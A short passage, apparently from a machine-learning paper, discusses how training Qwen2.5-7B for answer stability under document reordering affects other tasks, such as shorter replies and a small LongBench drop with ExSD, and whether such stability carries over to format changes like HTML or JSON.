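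Training for stability can also affect performance on other tasks. Reference answers in these question sets are often two words long, and after training on them, Qwen2.5-7B also gave short answers on tasks that need longer replies. ExSD avoids most of this problem by training on the model's own wording. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, by 1.5 points, about a third of the loss from training on reference answers.

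It is unknown whether a model trained to give stable answers when documents are reordered also does so when their format changes. None of these methods was tested by switching the same documents from plain text to HTML or JSON. Fine-tuning on SURE data did improve robustness to format changes, but the training examples included those changes. A model trained only on shuffled plain text might still change its answer when the cast page is given as a JSON record.
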